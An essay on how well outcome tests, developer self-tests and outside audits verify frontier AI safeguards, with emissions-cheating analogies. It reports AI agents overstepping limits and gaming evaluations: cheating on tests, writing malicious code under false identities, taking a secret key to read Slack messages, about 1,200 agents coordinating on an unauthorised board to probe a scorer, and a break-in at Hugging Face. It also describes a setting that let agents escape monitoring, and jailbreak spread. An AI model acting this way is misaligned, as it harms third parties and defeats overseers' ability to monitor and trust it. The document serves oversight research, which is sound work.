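If the 1,500 attacks were a random sample, the formula would imply that fewer than 1 in 500 such attacks work on the two strongest models. That is a good result, but it is hard to interpret because the other two rows show that the failure rate depended on the attacker as well as the safeguard. If each attack counts once, about 2 percent of the random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked, compared with 46 percent of the expert-guided ones.

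### Attackers who learn and share

An attacker can also make many attempts. Even if the attempts were random, the tester would need about sixty times as many trials without a failure to be confident that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 5 percent.

Real attackers see which requests the system blocks and which it answers, and change the next one accordingly. An attacker may therefore be much closer to success after a hundred failures than at the start, but the formula assumes the same chance of success on every attempt. Collman and colleagues write that a defender who covers 99 percent of the possible routes may stop only 1 percent of attacks. This is the extreme case, in which nearly every attacker finds the gap, but attackers who cooperate can come close to it.

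Suppose 10,000 people each have a different trick for getting past a classifier, and only one trick works. A tester who draws tricks at random will report a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the person whose trick works posts it online, the other 9,999 can use it, and the failure rate among them rises to nearly 100 percent, although the classifier has not changed. The test result was accurate at the time, but it did not show that this could happen.

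Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are, the same jailbreak becomes more serious when someone publishes it. The scale scores four things: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that is already public gets the full score on the last part, while one that took months of specialist work and that its discoverer kept confidential can score zero.

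Developers also learn, and they can watch for new tricks, repair the classifier and ban accounts. AISI lists faster repairs among the reasons for the progress it found. How often attacks succeed over a year therefore depends on how quickly attackers spread a trick and how quickly the developer blocks it, and tests on a single day measure neither. A developer could estimate its own speed by having red-teamers release a working trick to a few accounts and recording how long it takes to notice the trick.

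FAR.AI points out that an attacker can also take a request that one model refuses to a weaker competitor. A company can therefore meet its outcome standard without preventing the harm that the standard targets.

### The scoring can change the answer

Even with enough honest trials, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, faced this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

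The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The estimate is higher if cheated attempts count as successes than if they count as failures. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that gets around a test has shown some ability, though probably not the one the testers meant to measure. The problem extends beyond METR. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

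METR's figures measure the model's capability, not how well any safeguard works. They still matter here because if-then commitments tie safeguards to capability. If a framework required new protections once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, whether the developer had to add them for GPT-5.6 Sol would depend only on the scoring rule.

Tests of safeguards depend on similar choices. Under FAR.AI's rule, an attack that succeeds on 70 percent of harmful requests does not count as a universal jailbreak, although it could still be useful to a criminal. The two models with clean records might have lost them under a rule that counted any attack with a success rate above half. AISI's hours are also limited as a measure, because its testers recorded whether a model complied with a harmful request, which does not establish that the answer was accurate or that a novice could have used it. A model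 that confidently gives useless instructions would look more dangerous on this measure than it is.

Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In one of its examples, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, and Anthropic's scale rates it at the lowest level. This is sensible, but an outsider can't verify the rating from the model's answers alone and also has to know what other tools could do at the time.

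### A rough measure against a perfect record

Defenders of outcome standards can accept all these problems and still argue that outsiders learn more from a rough measure of the result than from a perfect record of what a company has installed. FAR.AI's test of four models supports this argument. All four had safeguards of some kind, so a checklist that recorded only whether safeguards were present would have rated them the same, yet the cost of breaking them differed by a factor of more than 200. Scoring rules can shift a figure a great deal, but changing the rule in this test from three quarters to two thirds would be unlikely to put Grok 4.5 level with Claude Fable 5.

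AISI's simulated network also had the kind of controls an auditor would look for. Administrators had to work from a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and the machines ran security software. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the design. An auditor could have confirmed all these controls without learning whether two AI models could get in.

The test conditions limit what the break-in shows. No security staff were watching the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections for technical reasons, and the OpenAI models ran without their usual safeguards. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the router also supports the case for such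 tests, because nobody had planned this weakness and a list of required controls would not have included it.

A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single break proves that a safeguard can be defeated, while a clean record only puts an upper bound on how often similar attacks succeed. Rough measures are therefore better at exposing weak safeguards than at certifying strong ones. FAR.AI says the same of the minimum standard it published with its results. Meeting that standard does not make a model secure, but a model that fails it can be broken with publicly documented techniques that other developers already defend against.

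The argument for rough measures is weaker for model weights than for classifiers. Anyone with an account and a small budget can attack a classifier thousands of times, and a developer can repeat the test after every update. A realistic attempt to steal the weights takes specialists weeks and needs the company's permission, so a company might allow one a year. Eleven months after a team has tried and failed to steal the weights, a complete and current log of two-party approvals may be better evidence than that failure.

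## How far do outcome claims rest on the developer's own tests?

Developers control how most outcome tests in AI are run and reported. For example, a company that lets a team try to steal its model weights once a year decides who is on the team, how long it has, and what to tell the public about the results. Vehicle manufacturers had much less control over the American government's emissions tests, yet some sold engines that met the limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road.

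### Engines that passed in the laboratory

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form harmful ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits these emissions through an outcome standard. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes two occasions when manufacturers passed the test but defeated its purpose.

In the 1990s the EPA's laboratory test ran truck engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force) and averaged the results, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. But a truck on a motorway may hold nearly the same speed for hours. Engine settings that save fuel tend to produce more nitrogen oxides, and the manufacturers allegedly programmed their engines to switch to them after a period on the open road. An engine could therefore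 have low emissions in the EPA's test but emit much more for most of a working day.

The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. By one estimate, this was equivalent to adding 65 million cars a year to American roads, and Coglianese and Nash say it may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. In 1998 the EPA sued the leading manufacturers, which agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest enforcement settlement. The manufacturers disputed that they had installed "defeat devices", which the law forbade, and because they settled, no court decided whether they had.

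Software in Volkswagen's cars apparently detected laboratory monitoring equipment and kept emissions down only while the equipment was connected. Some of the company's engines could not meet the American limit without losing performance, according to the environmental policy magazine Resources. The Passat injected urea to break down nitrogen oxides in its exhaust, but the think tank AEI reports that Volkswagen programmed it to inject less outside the test. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the limit according to Coglianese and Nash, or up to 40 times according to an earlier account in The Regulatory Review. This went on for nearly seven years and led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

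Researchers at West Virginia University, not regulators, found the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a small non-profit group, paid them to drive two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable instruments measuring the exhaust. The researchers also tested a BMW, which mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments were probably not at fault. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and admitted the deception only in September 2015, more than a year after the researchers published.

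A product can also pass a test and miss the goal without any deception. Early American air bags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. They did, but they also killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents because they inflated with a force meant for a larger body. Coglianese calls this tunnel vision in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. He distinguishes it from "teaching to the test", in which a firm satisfies the letter of a standard in whatever way suits it best. An AI developer could do either without writing deceptive code.

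### What the developer gets to choose

The EPA at least wrote the emissions test and set the limit. A frontier AI developer usually writes the tests and sets the limits for its own models, then runs the tests and interprets the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates these choices well. A system card is a model card that also covers the protections around the model.

Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology if, among other things, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI had three tests for this ability, but before testing Astra it began replacing two of them with three new ones. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes its approach as preliminary.

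OpenAI had good reasons to retire the two tests. In one, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. Some earlier versions of Astra worked out the number because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI also reported Astra's scores on both retired tests one last time, and they were far below the old thresholds. Without those scores, nobody outside could have ruled out that OpenAI had dropped the tests because Astra would fail them.

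A developer can also decide that a model needs no new tests. In August 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so its policy did not require new evaluations. The company ran some automated tests voluntarily.

Weak testing makes a company's AI look safer, because testers who don't try hard enough miss both dangerous capabilities and holes in the safeguards. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, giving it web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It succeeded after 29 hours. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure.

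Scoring can have the same effect. On a set of 60 questions about practical biology, Astra answered 63 percent correctly, below the 80 percent threshold. But it had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counted the refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score to 90 percent. OpenAI treated Astra as dangerous enough in biology to need its "High" protections, the level below Critical.

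Test results depend on which version the developer tests. Experts later found that the browser Astra had broken into lacked some of the public release's security features, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. The model can also come in several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model offered in two configurations with different levels of safeguards, so a good refusal rate for Fable does not show what a Mythos customer could obtain. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public product. Either choice can be sensible, but readers need to know which version the company tested.

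On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Six days later, OpenAI revised the full system card to spell out the limits of such evidence, including that observing no failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The overview carries no such warning, though more people will probably read it because it is short. OpenAI lists its changes to the card with dates, so outsiders can see what it changed. One change corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after OpenAI found that it had misconfigured the test.

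Developers may also decide for themselves whether a result is good enough. OpenAI's leaders determined that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. A developer can also redefine what counts as enough. Anthropic's threshold for the threat from novel biological and chemical weapons used to be whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker, and is now whether it could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI blogger thezvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, and that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the model's system card but a revision in its policy. If he is right about the threshold, a model could stay below it with an ability that would have crossed the old one.

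A company's assessment of its own models does not always favour the company. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking, which obliged it to restrict its staff's use of the model and pause work that did not comply.

### Sorting the claims about GPT-6 Astra

Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested Astra's knowledge and refusals. Gray Swan, a security company, tested its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. AISI and Apollo Research looked for deception and unauthorised actions, and four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks.

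The table sorts the main safeguard claims by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Evidence that OpenAI reports | What an outsider did |
|---|---|---|
| Astra refuses dangerous biology requests | It refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should | Tested it |
| Astra resists hidden instructions | Gray Swan estimated that 8.5 percent of attacks succeed within 15 attempts | Tested it |
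| Astra's safeguards resist jailbreaks | Four firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria | Tested it |
| Astra stays within its authorised scope | It made no attacks in OpenAI's test, but did in AISI's | Tested it |
| The biological safeguards address the right threats | Selected third parties gave feedback on OpenAI's threat scenarios | Read documents |
| Monitors catch misuse | OpenAI's own set of difficult examples | Outside checks not reported |
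| Controls protect the model weights | A list of the kinds of control in place | Outside checks not reported |
| The safeguards are sufficient for release | An internal Safeguards Report | Outside checks not reported |

The outside testers mostly checked similar claims with their own questions instead of repeating OpenAI's work. The closest thing to a repeat measured an ability, not a safeguard. OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology questions and reported 55.8 percent, or 63.1 percent if refusals count as correct. SecureBio, which leaves out refused questions, got 57.8 percent on its virology test. Working separately, the two organisations would have reached much the same view of the model.

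OpenAI's and SecureBio's results agreed less closely on refusals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of the most severe biology requests and 97.0 percent of the ambiguous ones. SecureBio's figure was 82.9 percent. These figures could all be correct, because the requests differed and an answer can be safe without being a refusal. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would think the protection closer to complete than SecureBio's figure suggests.

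Both did find that Astra had become stricter with harmless requests. SecureBio reported that Astra allowed 95.3 percent of them, down from 99 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Strictness can itself cause harm, and Coglianese gives the example of American medicine containers that had to be child-resistant. Many adults also found them hard to open, so once they got a container open, they left it that way.

AISI made the most useful addition, because its result conflicted with OpenAI's. OpenAI had planted tempting targets beside very difficult hacking problems, to see whether a model that got stuck would attack something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 percent of cases and Astra never did. AISI gave Astra a similar kind of problem in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as writing harmful code for open-source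 projects and inventing false identities to get it accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI acknowledges that its test covered only two planted services, and it published AISI's findings in the same document.

The four red-teaming firms' lack of findings is harder to assess. OpenAI gave them more access than a customer gets, including information on which layer of protection had blocked a request, but it does not name the firms or say how long they spent. It also defined a finding as a jailbreak that got the model to do things OpenAI's policies should block while leaving it able to do the task well. That definition is reasonable, since a jailbreak that makes the model much less capable is of little use to a criminal, but a broader one might have produced some findings.

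Outsiders who read a developer's documents can catch mistakes that testers would miss. OpenAI built its biological safeguards around three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and keeps them secret because they could help a real attacker. A specialist allowed to read them might notice a missing type of attacker, which testing against the same three scenarios would not reveal. But the specialist would still have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well the safeguards handle those scenarios.

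OpenAI's claims about protecting Astra's model weights are among those that rest on the company's word. OpenAI says that it encrypts the files and uses access controls, limits on outgoing traffic, dedicated detection of weight theft and an insider-risk programme. It reports no result from anyone trying to steal the weights. The system card therefore offers evidence about the measures protecting the weights but almost none about outcomes, although OpenAI gives detailed outcome figures for jailbreaks.

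Another claim of this kind concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. The claim may well be true, and it matters for deciding whether customers were ever at risk, but an outsider would need the old model, the old safeguards and a copy of the test to check it.

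### The case for testing your own model

Developer testing is still useful. A company's staff know their model best and can test it months before any outsider sees it. They have records of how earlier models failed, know the internal rules that the safeguards enforce, and can read Astra's written reasoning, which shows why an attack worked. OpenAI says this makes weaknesses easier to find than they would be for outsiders.

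Developers can also put far more computing and time into testing than outside firms can. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100 chips or their equivalent, the same as running one chip for almost 23 years. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI responded with countermeasures. The four outside firms reported nothing comparable, perhaps because OpenAI had already closed the gaps. Apollo Research, which had three days with Astra, concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, partly because it had so little time.

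Some dangers arise during development, before an outsider could help. Astra could already act on OpenAI's own systems at that stage, so the company required it to pass certain tests before staff could use it. OpenAI could replay 54,218 real tasks from its employees' work, which no outsider had. It found 34 serious flags for Astra, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. OpenAI published this example and three others, and reported that flags for searching out passwords and keys had become more common.

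Companies have good reasons to find such problems, since customers who lose data will blame them. But the conflict of interest is strongest when a bad result would delay a release. Readers can therefore largely trust a developer's unfavourable results, and should be more careful with the favourable ones. Outside testers are most useful where a developer reports success on a question that matters to the release decision.

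### What a reporting standard would ask for

A reader can judge a developer's test only if the developer describes it properly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what companies had published about prompt injection for an earlier generation of models. Anthropic reported that it prevented 96 percent of attacks, or 99.4 percent with additional safeguards. OpenAI reported a score of 0.86 for how well its models prioritized one kind of instruction over another. Fujitsu, which tested GPT-5 independently, found that about 20 percent of its attacks worked. These figures measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank the models.

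Even figures within one company's card can be hard to reconcile. OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of hidden-instruction attacks, while Gray Swan's 8.5 percent is the success rate for attackers allowed up to 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's rate would imply that about 3 percent of attackers succeed within 15 attempts. Harder attacks and different scenarios presumably explain the remaining gap, but readers can work this out only because both parties stated what they counted.

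In 2025 researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons. It asks developers to explain how a test relates to the threat, how they built and scored it, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how human experts did on it, and how the results affected their decisions. OpenAI reports much of this for Astra's abilities in biology. For the virology questions, for example, it gives the number of questions, the scoring rule, the performance of 36 experts and the threshold it based on their performance.

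A similar standard for safeguards would cover the choices that a developer can use, knowingly or not, to improve its result:

- The company lists its planned tests and pass marks before it sees any results, and explains any test it later drops.
- It states the hours, skills, tools and access that testers had, and how many attempts they made, including the failures.
- It publishes a fingerprint of the exact model and settings tested, and says what changed before release.
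- It reports every planned result, with the uncertainty, and keeps earlier versions of the report online.
- It names who decided that the result was sufficient and records any objections.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials whose organisers had not registered them before enrolling patients. This makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial or change its main measure afterwards. An AI developer could register its tests in advance too, though it would sometimes have good reason to add a test partway through, after learning something new about the model.

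Some test details cannot be public, because questions about making weapons could help someone make them and a model might learn published answers during training. The developer could give the questions to an independent body and publish only a digital fingerprint of the file. If someone later doubted the result, that body could rerun the test and use the fingerprint to show that nobody had altered the questions.

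Good reporting lets others check a developer's work, but it is not itself a check. A developer can truthfully complete every reporting item after a weak test, although readers would at least see, for example, that the testers had only two days. A developer could also report false numbers, which only someone with access to its systems could detect.

### Is there a road test for AI?

The diesel cases show the risk of tests that a manufacturer can anticipate. OpenAI trains Astra to withstand attacks written by automated attackers and then tests it partly with attacks of the same kind. As a precaution, it took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that it had not used to create training data. The EPA took no such precaution with truck engines, and manufacturers knew the test speeds and torques in advance. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect tests, and AI models can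 sometimes do so without being programmed to.

The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker as an accusation against OpenAI, because Volkswagen hid what its cars did on the road, while OpenAI published several embarrassing results. The truck engines are a better parallel, because their manufacturers could claim they had done what the test required.

The Volkswagen case doesn't show how to catch an AI company that misleads. Researchers measured the pollution itself, using cars of the same kind that the public was driving, and compared it with a numerical legal limit. The nearest AI equivalent is an outside attack on the protections, such as FAR.AI's, but it measures whether a model answers a test request, not whether a criminal has used an answer to hurt anyone.

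An outsider's unannounced test may also overstate how well a model's safeguards work. OpenAI applies a stricter version of Astra's refusal rules to accounts that it assesses as high-risk, and may restrict or ban accounts that keep asking for dangerous help. This is a sensible precaution, but a researcher who sends a thousand dangerous requests from one account looks like an attacker, and may find the model much more cautious than a criminal with a new account would. Volkswagen's software cut its cars' emissions when it detected a test. OpenAI's protections could similarly make the model more cautious during an unannounced test, though with no intention to deceive.

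Companies can also change a model overnight, whereas the cars Volkswagen had sold stayed as they were until owners brought them in. Outsiders cannot test some of the most important claims at all, because they have no access to the version of Astra that OpenAI's own staff use and cannot observe how many attempts to copy the weights its security team has stopped.

To learn how often Astra had helped a criminal, an outsider would need OpenAI's records of what people asked and what the model did. The company would have to agree to share them, or a law would have to require it. The records may not exist for customers whose data OpenAI has promised not to keep.

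## What can auditors and regulators establish with the access they get?

An auditor under contract or an official with legal powers can use access to a developer's records and systems to check claims that the public has to take on trust. Their findings depend on what the developer shows them, how long they stay, and how much they still have to accept without checking.

### Four levels of assurance

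Brundage and colleagues sort possible audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more, stays longer and relies less on the company's own claims. The table's last column applies the four checks on a safeguard (presence, operation, coverage and effect) to their levels.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Checks an auditor could make |
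|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, with safety classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company states | Presence, and some tests of effect |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving the auditor | Presence, operation in the sampled areas, and better tests of effect |
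| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Presence, operation and most of coverage |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the computing hardware | Very little | Presence, operation and coverage, even if the company tries to deceive |

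To check two-party authorization for model weights, an AAL-1 auditor would read the access policy and interview a few key staff, and would probably not notice if employees ignored the policy. An AAL-2 auditor could sample the access logs and find that approvers had stopped reading requests, but only in the systems sampled. An AAL-3 auditor could search for copies of the weights anywhere in the company. An AAL-4 auditor would also inspect buildings at short notice and offer rewards to employees who report theft or unexplained use of computing power.

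More access helps auditors much less in judging how well a safeguard works. An AAL-1 auditor can already attack a classifier and switch it off to see what the model does without it. With more access the auditor can design better tests, but they still cover only a sample of what attackers might try. Brundage and colleagues say that even an AAL-3 auditor may miss unknown weaknesses in techniques that the whole industry uses. The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for a company to fool its auditor. An AAL-4 auditor could establish that a classifier screens every request, but would still have to estimate from tests how many dangerous requests it misses.

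In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. With significant early investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they call both dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They very roughly estimate the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

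### Did the company keep its own rules?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company followed its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. Anthropic's yearly outside review is a compliance review because it covers only procedure.

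Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work, and technical evidence comes from examining logs, test results and live systems. A reviewer who sees only the organisation chart can confirm that someone is responsible for handling jailbreaks, but not that this person has read any reports of them.

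The reviewer must also turn the framework into questions with answers. Homewood and colleagues use the objective that a safety case should stay accurate after the company releases the model. They suggest five controls to support it:

- Two named people monitor the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
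- Staff review the threats every quarter.
- Staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

The reviewer can mark each control yes or no, because each should leave a record that two reviewers would read the same way. But the company has replaced an outcome with five prescribed safeguards. All five could be in place and the safety case could still be wrong, for example because both monitors missed a new kind of jailbreak. To find that out, the reviewer would need to understand the attack and judge whether it undermines the argument, and competent people might disagree.

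When a commitment is vague, reviewers may be unable to answer even the question about procedure. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of such commitments could become box-ticking, since almost any behaviour would comply. They suggest asking reviewers to list the commitments that need a clearer definition. The list would be useful to outsiders because they would learn which promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether they were kept.

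Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or own shares that could gain from a clean review before a launch. Lawyers may worry that a record showing that the company knew of a danger and did little about it could help someone sue for negligence. But some employees tell an independent reviewer things they have not told their managers. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

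### Working inside the developer's offices

Reviewers learn more if they can work alongside staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production. The paper argues that this approach suits AI companies because many risks depend on how a company uses its models internally, which testers cannot see through an interface.

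METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In one, changing a software setting made the system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so they were much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitoring system was working, but its coverage depended on a setting that a reviewer using a questionnaire would not have asked about.

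For its second assessment, after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, METR worked at OpenAI for six days with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim had been to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

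That is strong evidence that OpenAI's isolation of the agents failed, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. When the first set of transcripts proved limited, the investigators asked OpenAI for a fuller one. Charnock and colleagues see such follow-up requests as one of the main advantages of working on site.

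Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised them employee-like access. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced by December 2026 that it would allow at least some form of them. Charnock and colleagues want the arrangement to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a route for taking serious concerns to the board. They would start with the monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. They would leave the protection of model weights for later, so the promise that is hardest for outsiders to verify would stay largely untested.

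To reassure nervous developers, they suggest that a contract could let the company withdraw before the evaluators publish. If companies used that clause after bad findings, most published reports would be favorable, which could undermine their other suggestions.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR offered companies a similar clause in its first broad review of the industry, published in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

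METR examined what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. No compliance review would have produced this judgement, in which an outsider assessed effects across four competing companies.

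METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the exercise it describes the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date. METR discloses that any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether others started and withdrew. The four participating companies could have METR remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the detail highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

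METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, unlike in some earlier arrangements. Still, METR was cautious about comparisons and left out information that customers and regulators would want. The public could learn from the exercise that the industry had a problem, but not which company had it worst.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports have received the most detailed outside review so far. In February 2026 the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR drew on non-public material to assess this claim and concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR published an original and an updated version of the review because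 it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A reviewer can thus get a company to improve its argument without running its own tests.

Anthropic published its second report in August. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the section on misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find flaws in an argument, but they have to assume that the facts in it are true.

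METR had far more information for its review of the section on automated research, because it was also conducting an 11-week assessment inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

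METR saw internal evidence but could not settle how much AI had sped up Anthropic's development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Some of its evidence on productivity came from interviews and informal polls, in which staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR had no comparison period without AI to check these estimates against.

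Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the formal review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Reviewers could easily disagree about whether a threshold worded that way has been crossed, however much access they have.

The August report also shows what outside checks can miss. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". If the gap left some requests unscreened, an auditor could have found it by comparing the number of requests the models answered with the number the classifiers scored, but not by only confirming that the classifiers were running.

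### What the law asks a checker to confirm

METR could examine these companies from the inside only because they allowed it. Lawmakers have begun to require outside checks, but their requirements differ considerably in what the checker must confirm. The table describes the 2025 versions of the two California bills.

| Regime | Who checks | What the checker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party retained by the developer, every year from 2028 | Whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on frameworks |
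| California SB 813 | Private bodies authorised by the state | Whether a developer that volunteers for certification takes enough care |
| California AB 1405 | A state agency that registers AI auditors | Who may carry out certain audits |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | Whether a developer complies, and what systemic risks its model poses |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | Whatever the signatories agree to, since the accord is voluntary |

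Illinois's SB 315 requires an "independent audit of compliance", as Charnock and colleagues quote it, but the developer writes much of what the auditor checks against. If the developer's framework promises "appropriate" protection for model weights, the auditor has to decide what that means or accept the developer's interpretation. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess whether their protections work. An auditor can confirm that this description exists without learning whether they do.

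A company may also write a separate framework to satisfy the law, as Anthropic has. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that this framework has no binding provisions on Anthropic's internal use of its models. If he is right, an auditor who checked only that document would have no reason to look at internal agents, where METR found the most cause for concern.

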